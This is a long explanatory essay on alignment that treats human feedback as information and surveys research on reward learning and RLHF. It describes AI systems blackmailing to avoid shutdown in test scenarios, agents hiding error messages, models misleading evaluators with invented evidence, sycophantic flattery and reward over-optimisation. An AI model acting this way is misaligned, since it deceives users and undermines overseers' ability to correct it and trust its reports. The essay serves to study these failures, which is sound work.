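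This restatement addresses some criticisms of the hypothesis. Lambert, among others, had objected that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree, but they treat the target score as part of the question. A program the size of a single photograph brought the 32B model to 78.4% on the maths problems, and much larger programs hardly improved the score. They also found that retraining the final layer, as Chen and colleagues did, produces neither short programs nor high accuracy, so that method's shortfall in maths doesn't show that maths needs a large change.

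On this view, pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training lets a much shorter program reach it. The pretrained 7B model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. The post-training data included the benchmark's own training problems, which may explain part of the reduction.

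### Thirteen numbers and ninety thousand rewards

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest updates so far. Its method freezes a model's weights, adds fixed random patterns built from the main directions in each weight matrix, and trains only the strengths of these patterns. With 13 strengths (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised an instruction-tuned 7B model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 strengths, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

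Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the attempt succeeded. If this explanation is correct, a demonstration can contain far more information than a reward and still be a less efficient way to select what the model already knows.

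Some of the gain may have come from format, since in a different set-up the same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The improvement was larger on harder problems, where training 196 numbers raised the average score over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method, which can shrink an update to a single number, to calculate guarantees about performance on new problems. An update that small has little room to memorise training answers, so success on the training problems is better evidence of success on new ones.

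But finding even a small update can take a lot of feedback. The 13 numbers occupy 208 bits. To find them, Morris and colleagues trained the model on 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem, so it received 90,000 rewards. Similarly, a four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits, but someone who can only try codes and see whether they work will need about 5,000 attempts on average. The 3 bits in the example above are also a minimum, which a learner reaches only if each piece of feedback divides the remaining candidates evenly.

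The evidence on small updates also comes mostly from maths, translation and checkable instructions. A program can score all of these, but it can't score how good an answer is for the person who receives it.

### Conveying values through reasons

A developer could also select values by describing them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It generally puts safety first, meaning that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, on the grounds that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

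An explanation like this is short because it relies on the reader's knowledge. It doesn't have to list every kind of oversight or every way of undermining it. A model that understands the reason can infer that deleting an activity log is probably a problem, even if no example involves logs. The same explanation would select nothing in a reader that had no knowledge of human language or institutions.

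*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on reasons with training on examples of good conduct alone. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of transcripts and measured how often it still did such things.

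| Additional training data | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant acts well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

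A *token* is a word or part of a word. In the second and third rows the assistant always did the right thing, so the difference is in what it said about its choice. The advice data was the most surprising, because it never showed an AI system facing temptation, only an assistant discussing a user's dilemma. A model trained on this data also did better in a broader audit than models trained on scenarios resembling the test.

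The comparison isn't a pure test of reasons against examples, because the transcripts may have differed in attitude as well as in how much reasoning they contained. To get more reasoning, the researchers gave extra instructions to the model that wrote the transcripts, then removed these before training. The most effective set told the model to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans.

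Still, the way the researchers made the data is good evidence for the selection view. Those instructions were fewer than 80 words long. For the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers, then rewrote them using the relevant part of the constitution. Most of the ethical reasoning therefore came from the same model that had taken harmful actions in 22% of the tests. The model could already reason well about ethics, and training made it do so without a reminder.

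The researchers also had models write documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, then trained a model on these as if they were ordinary pretraining text. With a large enough set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In terms of the first table, pretraining gives the model a prior that favours the wrong candidate, and the new stories correct it.

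### Bits about the right thing

Wentworth once described the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits about human values to narrow the search for a safe system. In a later discussion he said the difficulty was less in getting enough bits than in getting bits that are *about* human values. His critic in that discussion compared the problem to having a fast connection with someone who speaks another language, where there is plenty of capacity but the messages need translation.

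Wentworth calls the underlying difficulty the *pointers problem*. People mostly value things they don't observe directly, which exist as variables in their own models of the world. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see the friend smile. To act on that wish, an AI system needs something in its own model that corresponds to the friend's happiness, and the developer needs a way to pick it out. Sometimes there may be no counterpart to find. For example, a person who wants to please the ghosts in their house cares about something that isn't in an accurate model of the world. People may also value things whose state they have never tried to work out or can't determine from what they observe.

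One reply is that ordinary language already provides the translation. If an AI system understands English as well as people do, a developer can refer to happiness in a sentence. Language models have made this reply much stronger than it was when Wentworth posed the problem. A person who asks for the butter can expect a capable system to identify the right object, and often to understand more abstract words too.

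Wentworth answers that training may not select the right variable even if it exists. Suppose a developer trains a system to get a button pressed as often as possible, and promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. Even if the system understands exactly what the developer wants, including that the generator should be safe, its reward depends only on the button. It will therefore have no reason to avoid a harmful side effect that the developer won't notice until after pressing the button.

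The arithmetic still holds despite this objection. Three bits are enough to choose among eight candidates, but only if they come from something that distinguishes the right candidate from the others, and labels may not do that.

### Goodness and approval

A model trained on a wide range of text has learned both what people think is good and what they tend to approve of. Most preference labels are consistent with both. In Wentworth's terms, these are two variables that a label could point to.

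Suppose a model at first considers two readings of its feedback equally likely. On the goodness reading, raters choose the better answer 75% of the time, and on the approval reading, they choose the more appealing one 75% of the time. In 19 pairs out of 20, the better answer is also the more appealing one, so both readings predict the same labels and the odds between them don't change. In the remaining pairs, the worse answer is more appealing, perhaps because it states a falsehood with confidence. Raters choose it 75% of the time, as the approval reading predicts, whereas the goodness reading predicts 25%.

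Each label on a pair of that kind adds an average of 0.79 bits to the log odds in favour of approval. A thousand labels include about 50 on such pairs, which together add about 40 bits, or odds of around a trillion to one. Even if pretraining had made goodness 1,000 times as likely as approval, about 250 labels would typically be enough to cancel that advantage.

Developers don't usually calculate these odds when they train a reward model, but training similarly tends to favor a model that tracks approval, because that model predicts the labels better and so receives a lower penalty. The model's knowledge may make the problem worse, since a model that has learned how flattery works can represent approval very accurately.

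The same knowledge also suggests a remedy. A model that has learned how people fall for confident falsehoods could consider a third reading, in which raters try to choose good answers but make exactly these mistakes. This reading predicts the same labels as the approval reading, so the labels no longer favour either one. The choice between them then depends on the prior and any evidence from outside the labels.

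A written explanation can supply such evidence. A developer can tell a model, "We want the right answer, even when we would prefer another." No label on a pair of answers can express that. But if the developer then rewards the model according to raters' choices, the model still gets more reward for the answer raters prefer. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they selected transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training, which worked even less well than keeping every transcript in which the assistant acted properly. They think the preference model was a poor judge of conduct in such situations, and they say developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

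### Whether pretraining escapes the lower bound

Another objection is that human values are too numerous to convey. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial. They have M objectives to discuss, and each agent starts with private information and its own prior. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

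M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of values therefore doubles the minimum, no matter how rational the agents are or how much computing power they have. For two agents and a tolerance of 1%, the expression gives about 2,700 for 100 values and 27,000 for 1,000, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. These numbers are modest, but the bound becomes impossible to meet when every situation needs its own objective, since 100 yes-or-no features produce about 10³⁰ situations. Nayebi concludes that developers should agree on a small set of values instead of trying to encode all of them.

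In an online exchange, a critic suggested that pretraining could make a large M harmless, because if the pretraining text implies nearly everything about human values, the developer only has to supply a pointer to them. Nayebi replied that a pointer is an index into a large set of hypotheses, and that building the index means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining. The bound applies wherever the bits come from. The critic accepted this but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since a training set of 30 trillion tokens contains roughly 10¹⁵ bits.

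Nayebi is right that a pretrained learner still has to get its information from somewhere. In the earlier example, the learner still needs 20 bits, of which the text supplies 17 and feedback supplies 3. But the selection view concerns only the 3 bits from feedback, and the critic is right that Nayebi's bound doesn't rule it out. Like Cao's bound, Nayebi's concerns a specially constructed case. It shows that the agents need this many bits for some objectives and priors. In an earlier version of the proof, in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the agents have private inputs and every input is equally likely, so nothing an agent had read beforehand could help it guess what the others know. People write about human values constantly, so text can help a learner guess them. Where it does, feedback could have to supply far fewer bits than in the worst case.

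Some of what people want does resemble the hard case. A system cannot learn from any amount of pretraining which songs a user would like at their mother's funeral. A model may have learned what people tend to choose, which reduces the number of questions needed, but someone still has to supply this user's particular choices.

### Knowing values and acting on them

A system can know a great deal about human values without acting on them. In another reply to Wentworth, a critic imagined explaining happiness to an alien until both understood the concept the same way. The alien might still not care whether humans were happy, which the critic saw as a separate problem of motivation.

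In an example Kutasov and colleagues give from the blackmail scenario, a model wrote in its reasoning that using someone's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then continued with the plan because being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its assigned goal. The model already had the relevant moral concept. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, though changing the name doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge of right and wrong.

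The researchers were concerned that a model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. Among their experimental models, those that remembered more of it also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less often. But after training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tested only whether a model could describe Claude's values would overestimate how far it had adopted them.

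If a small amount of training can select good behaviour, a small amount may also undo it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety training. They restored 88% of the lost alignment by adding back the changes to the final layer, with no loss of accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

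## When feedback points the learner the wrong way

When a learner treats feedback as noisy evidence, raters' mistakes matter less as labels accumulate, but only if its estimate of the raters' reliability is roughly right. If it overestimates their reliability, each new label can increase its confidence in a wrong conclusion.

### Labels that are wrong more often than right

Suppose raters compare answers to hard questions, where the worse answer tends to sound more convincing, and choose the better answer only 40% of the time. The learner assumes they choose it 80% of the time. Before seeing each label, it considers the two answers equally likely to be better.

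A label carries 1 − H(0.4), or about 0.03 bits, of mutual information about which answer is better. But the learner gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever answer the rater picks. When the rater is right, the learner's probability for the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.68 bits. When the rater is wrong, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of 1.32 bits. The average change is

0.4 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.4 = −0.52 bits

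More labels on the same question make the learner more confident in the worse answer. Each label changes its odds by a factor of four. Out of 100 labels, about 60 favour the worse answer and 40 the better one, so the learner ends up with odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the worse answer. A learner that knew the true rate would treat each label as weak evidence for the answer the rater rejected. The same 100 labels would give it odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the better answer.

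The assumed 80% accuracy could be correct as an average. If four-fifths of questions are easy, and raters get 90% of those and 40% of the hard ones right, their overall accuracy is 80%. The learner then gains an average of 0.28 bits per label across all questions but loses an average of 0.52 bits per label on the hard ones, a loss that a developer who checked only the overall figure would miss.

### What counts as misinformation

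Skyrms counts a signal as *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is *deception* if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Neither definition requires intent, so both can apply to fireflies, bacteria or machines.

Fallis and Lewis argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that both definitions are too broad. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. Your probabilities change from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The probability you assign to the other empty cup has gone up, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup.

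Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, which can be measured in several ways. On the logarithmic measure, which gave the −0.52 bits above, a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state. The *Brier score* adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities, so it also depends on how the receiver divides the remaining probability among the false states. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the measures, which agree in most of their cases.

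Fallis and Lewis also tighten the requirement that the sender benefit, because they think the benefit has to explain why the sender keeps misleading the receiver. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have received if the receiver had known the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender gets 4 by misleading the receiver and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so it benefits by Skyrms's test. But it could get 12 by sending a signal that revealed nothing. Selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer, so its use looks like an accident. Fallis and Lewis don't require the receiver to lose anything, since people tell white lies for the listener's own good.

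By this standard, a rater who overlooks an error misinforms the learner but doesn't deceive it, because the rater gains nothing from the mistake. A language model in training is also a sender, since raters judge its answers. If raters reward convincing falsehoods more than admissions of ignorance, training makes them more common. The model can then deceive its raters in Fallis and Lewis's sense, whether or not it has intentions.

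In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. A sender and receiver with partly different interests may settle on a code that gives each some of what they want, yet Skyrms's definition can still classify signals in that code as deceptive. Similarly, the 75% annotator's preference labels help on average even though some of them mislead.

### The priced-in lie

Once receivers expect a lie, it may no longer mislead them. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates this with a male firefly entering a new area. The area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash raises the probability of a mate to 1. Then some predators begin to copy the flash. A male that sees a predator flash becomes certain it is a mate, which is clearly misinformation.

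Over many generations, the males' responses adapt to the mimics. If every mate and predator now flashes, a flash means a 2/3 chance of a mate and a 1/3 chance of a predator. When a predator flashes, the probability of the true state, that it is a predator, doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. The flash is therefore no longer misleading, and Fallis and Lewis accept that it is sneaky but no longer deceptive.

Readers of the post objected with cases in which a lie still works. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and that the other 2% are evil liars. You ask a liar, "Are you good?" and the liar says yes. Your probability that the person is an evil liar rises from 2% to 4%, which moves you towards the truth. But your probability that the person is evil falls from 51% to 4%, which moves you away from it. Whether the lie misled you therefore depends on whether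 you distinguish all three kinds of people or only good from evil.

In another case, someone is searching for an object that lies to their north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest name the opposite direction. If the object is to the north and a lying witness says "south", the searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which is an improvement on the logarithmic measure. But their probability for south rises to 2/3, so they go the wrong way. The searcher is also worse off by the Brier score, which rises from 0.75 to 0.89 (higher is worse).

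Skyrms and Barrett define a signal's propositional meaning by the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Under this definition, the flash means "mate here" because mates want the males to find them, and it is still false when a predator sends it, no matter how well the males have adapted.

To account for raters' errors, a learner needs the right observation model. If it knows that raters are right only 40% of the time, it gains an average of 0.03 bits per label, though the labels that raters get right now mislead it. Accounting for the errors stops them from doing harm on average but doesn't restore the information they removed, just as the adapted firefly still faces a one-in-three chance that the flash comes from a predator.

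### Raters who see only part of the outcome

A learner can go wrong because a rater was mistaken about what happened, or because the learner misread a rater who was right. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how raters make mistakes when they see only part of what a system did. In the paper's model, the rater sees some of the evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the system's attempts by their expected value under that belief. The learner assumes the rater saw everything.

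In one published example, an agent has to install graphics software and can choose to hide any error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time, and success is worth 6, skipping it 0, a reported failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the rater considers a skipped installation and a hidden failure equally likely, they would value a silent log at −3.

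| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and reports errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide errors. The rater would prefer that it report them only if they were more than 5/6 sure that a log with no errors meant a hidden failure.

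A rater's suspicion can cause a different problem. In a second example, the log shows no output when an installation succeeds, unless the agent chooses to print a long, tedious record. If the rater doubts that no output means success, RLHF trains the agent to print the record, although the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

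They call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, in which a system looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which a system sacrifices real value so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that at least one of them must occur if RLHF settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, while the behaviour that is really best doesn't look best. (The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.) The reason is simple:

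apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained system looks better than the best one but is worse. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, or its underestimation lower.

If the rater knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, apparent and true value would be equal on average. As in the earlier example, the rater would expect the lie and allow for it. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge and perfect reasoning unrealistic.

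### Models that persuade their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training produces this kind of behaviour. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The 35 reading evaluators and 10 programming evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

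The researchers trained a reading model separately with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a trial had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
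|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The reading models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model learned to write less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% are right 41.5% of the time, so a learner that trusted them would be in nearly the same position as the learner in the 40% example.

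Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, removing the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter as its answer to about 98% of the questions.

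They then repeated the experiment with Chatbot Arena votes and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both that model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that the missing passage realistically simulates raters who don't have time to check long documents, and add that popular training software often shortens inputs. Some supervision does fit that description, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts.

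The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model rewarded only for persuasion, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they point to a production system where it did.

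### The 2025 sycophancy failure

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*: it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, it said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment separating their effects, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

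The company's checks before the release relied on similar evidence. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' positive response. More ratings of the same kind would probably have strengthened the case for release.

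Many of these users may not have made a mistake, since someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may be accurately reporting that they enjoyed it. The error is treating that enjoyment as evidence that the answer was good for them. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its later account, it accepted that it was responsible for interpreting the ratings correctly.

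### Sound feedback, wrong reading

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she might prefer a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly confusing means with ends can turn out, even when the person's choice was sensible.

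The main example has three states: waiting, the means and the goal. The waiting state gives no reward, and an agent takes a long time to leave it, say 100 steps on average. The agent then reaches the means, which gives a reward of −1 for each step spent there. From the means it can move to the goal, which gives a reward of, say, 200 and sends it back to waiting. An agent that always moves on to the goal gets a total reward of 199 every 102 steps on average, or 1.95 per step. An agent that stays at the means averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

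The *value* of a state includes the rewards that a person expects to follow from it. The means has a high value because the goal is one step away. Suppose the learned reward is 95% true reward and 5% value, with value measured relative to the waiting state. The learned reward for the means is then 8.8 instead of −1. The agent stays there forever, because staying earns 8.8 per step and moving on earns only 2.05. With these numbers, about 1.5% value would be enough to make the agent stay.

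The theorem generalises this result for the three-state example. For any minimum share of value above zero, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step if the goal is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough.

A second theorem shows how value can get into the learned reward. Suppose people compare pairs of single-step clips that start from the same state, and they take into account where each step leads. A standard reward model assumes that they judge only the reward within each clip. Given unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the reward it learns is the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. In both cases people judge the clips correctly, and the error comes entirely from the observation model's assumption about what they are judging.

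Earlier experiments with Atari games produced a similar failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. One agent, whose reward model was learned from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the model rewarded being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that learned to value the one-minute exercises for their own sake might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming to therapy.

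Rewarding progress doesn't always have this effect. Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching a promising state, but it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves and, without discounting, adds nothing for staying. The learned reward in the three-state example gives the bonus again at every step. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem covers only that example, and that their exact definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real systems. They expect the danger to be greatest where the goal is rarely available and the agent can easily repeat a step towards it that is undesirable in itself.

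### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model can be accurate on almost every answer and still be a poor target for training. Suppose the true quality of a system's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining one has a quality of 0, but a weakness in the reward model gives it a score of 10. A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

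| Answers generated | Chance that at least one exploits the weakness | Average score of the answer kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Picking the answer that the reward model scores highest improves quality at first. With more candidates, the score keeps rising while quality falls back to where it started. This is *over-optimisation*, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The reward model is no worse than before, but a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one of the rare answers it scores too highly, and that answer is then picked.

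Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely and then generates more answers like them. A learner can't rely on raters' errors to average out during training, because an error that hardly affects the average answer can determine which answer scores highest. A developer who checked 100 random answers from the system in the table would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

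Wen and colleagues distinguish between bad answers that only the reward model scores too highly and those that also fool people. New labels can correct the reward model when people recognise a bad answer and reject it, but they confirm its high score when people are persuaded too. A model trained only against the reward model has a harder time exploiting people, because it has to find tricks that also work on them. But such tricks are easier to find if the reward model has learned people's weaknesses from their labels.

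### Modelling what raters believe

A learner could interpret feedback based on what the rater thought had happened. In an early simulation, people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, observe that a learner that knew what these people believed could treat their feedback as praise for grasping the ball.

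Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four versions of their two installation tasks, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a learner that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the labels were consistent with more than one answer.

Some ambiguity can remain even if the learner knows the rater's beliefs perfectly. In the graphics task, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. From the labels, the learner can infer only how much the rater values success on average over these two cases. A reward function that strongly favours success with errors hidden therefore fits the labels as well as the right one, and could still lead an agent to hide errors. When there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues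 prove that small enough mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Lang and Forré try to make the method more practical. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer or a robot, so the learner needs to model only their beliefs about the features that matter to them. Suppose a rater cares about whether a robot grasps a ball and whether it moves smoothly. If the rater sometimes believes that only one of these happened, the learner can infer from the scores how much each is worth. Otherwise, the rater always believes that both happened or neither did, and the learner can infer only what the two are worth together. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to work out what people believe, but they haven't tested this.

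### Checking labels and helping raters

Labels alone can't reveal a bias shared by all raters, so a developer needs some questions, though not many, whose answers are known from another source. In the 40% example, raters would typically get 8 out of 20 hard questions right, a result about 2,000 times as likely if their accuracy is 40% as if it is 80%. But a random sample of 20 questions would include only about four hard ones, so the developer has to look for the kinds of questions raters are likely to get wrong.

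This method revealed the problem in Wen and colleagues' study. For the reading task they used answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and for programming they used an average of 34 tests per problem. They also tried to detect misleading answers automatically from the model's internal activity. The detector recognised flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had trained to write it in response to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models in Wen and colleagues' study.

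Many questions about values have no agreed correct answers to check against. After the sycophancy failure, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users rate it well. Tests for known faults are useful, but OpenAI admitted that its evaluations won't catch everything. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

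Developers can also give raters more of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues' results support this indirectly, since their model learned to answer correctly only when it and the reward model judging it could see the full passage. People with only three minutes may not be able to use a long passage. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, search results improved people's judgements, but showing them an AI's verdict made them rely on it too much. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, which would help only if it answered honestly. They also suggest combining many cheap labels with a few from people who have seen everything.

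More evidence would not have helped with Montezuma's Revenge, because people could already see the ladder. The learner needed to know that they valued the top rung only because of where it led. A developer can sometimes separate the means from the end with a hypothetical question, such as asking Alice what she would choose if ice cream were as healthy as vegetables. If she picks the ice cream, she was eating vegetables for her health. But in an environment like the three-state example, the learner would have to separate the two almost perfectly, because mixing in just 1.5% instrumental value is enough to keep the agent at the means forever.

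## How context changes what a label says

Suppose a developer's data shows that a rater preferred a two-line answer to a two-page one. What a learner can conclude from this depends on circumstances the data may not include.

| Circumstance | What the choice is evidence of |
|---|---|
| The rater already knew the subject well | The long answer repeated things this rater knew |
| The long answer contained a serious error | The rater cares about accuracy |
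| The instructions were to pick the less harmful answer | The long answer included something dangerous |
| The rater was looking for a phone number | Long answers get in the way of this task |

The philosophers Jon Barwise and John Perry built a theory of information around this kind of dependence, in which one situation carries information about another only relative to a regularity that connects them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can learn from smoke that there is a fire only if they know that smoke and fire go together. The regularity also has to hold where the smoke is. In a theatre with a smoke machine, smoke is poor evidence of fire, whatever the audience believes.

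A learner has to build such regularities into its observation model. Suppose that for dangerous requests the more helpful of two answers is also the more harmful. Raters told to pick the more helpful answer do so 90% of the time, while raters told to pick the less harmful one pick the more helpful answer only 10% of the time. A learner that knows which instructions each rater had gets 0.53 bits of information per label about which answer is more helpful. If the two instructions are equally common and nobody recorded them, raters pick the more helpful answer half the time, and a label provides no information about which answer that is.

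### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for a circumstance that affected the feedback but is missing from the learner's data. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions they were given, the day of the week, or a random slip in their judgement. An option's value then depends partly on the context, but the learner has to give each option a single score.

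They proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their *Borda count*, which comes from an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of labels it wins against the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, the total number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the option's actual total. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give any option any score.

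Suppose people ask a chatbot to fix a faulty line of code. Answer A gives only the corrected line, B adds a short explanation, and C is a long tutorial. Sixty percent of the raters are in a hurry and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% are learning to program and rank them B, C, A. All the raters rank honestly and make no mistakes.

| Comparison | Hurried raters (60%) | Learners (40%) | Votes for the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
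|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | A | C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | B | B | 100% | 82% |

On average, A wins 60% of its votes, B 70% and C 20%. The learned ranking therefore puts B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Xing produced a similar reversal with raters who overlooked differences between options, whereas the raters here notice all of them.

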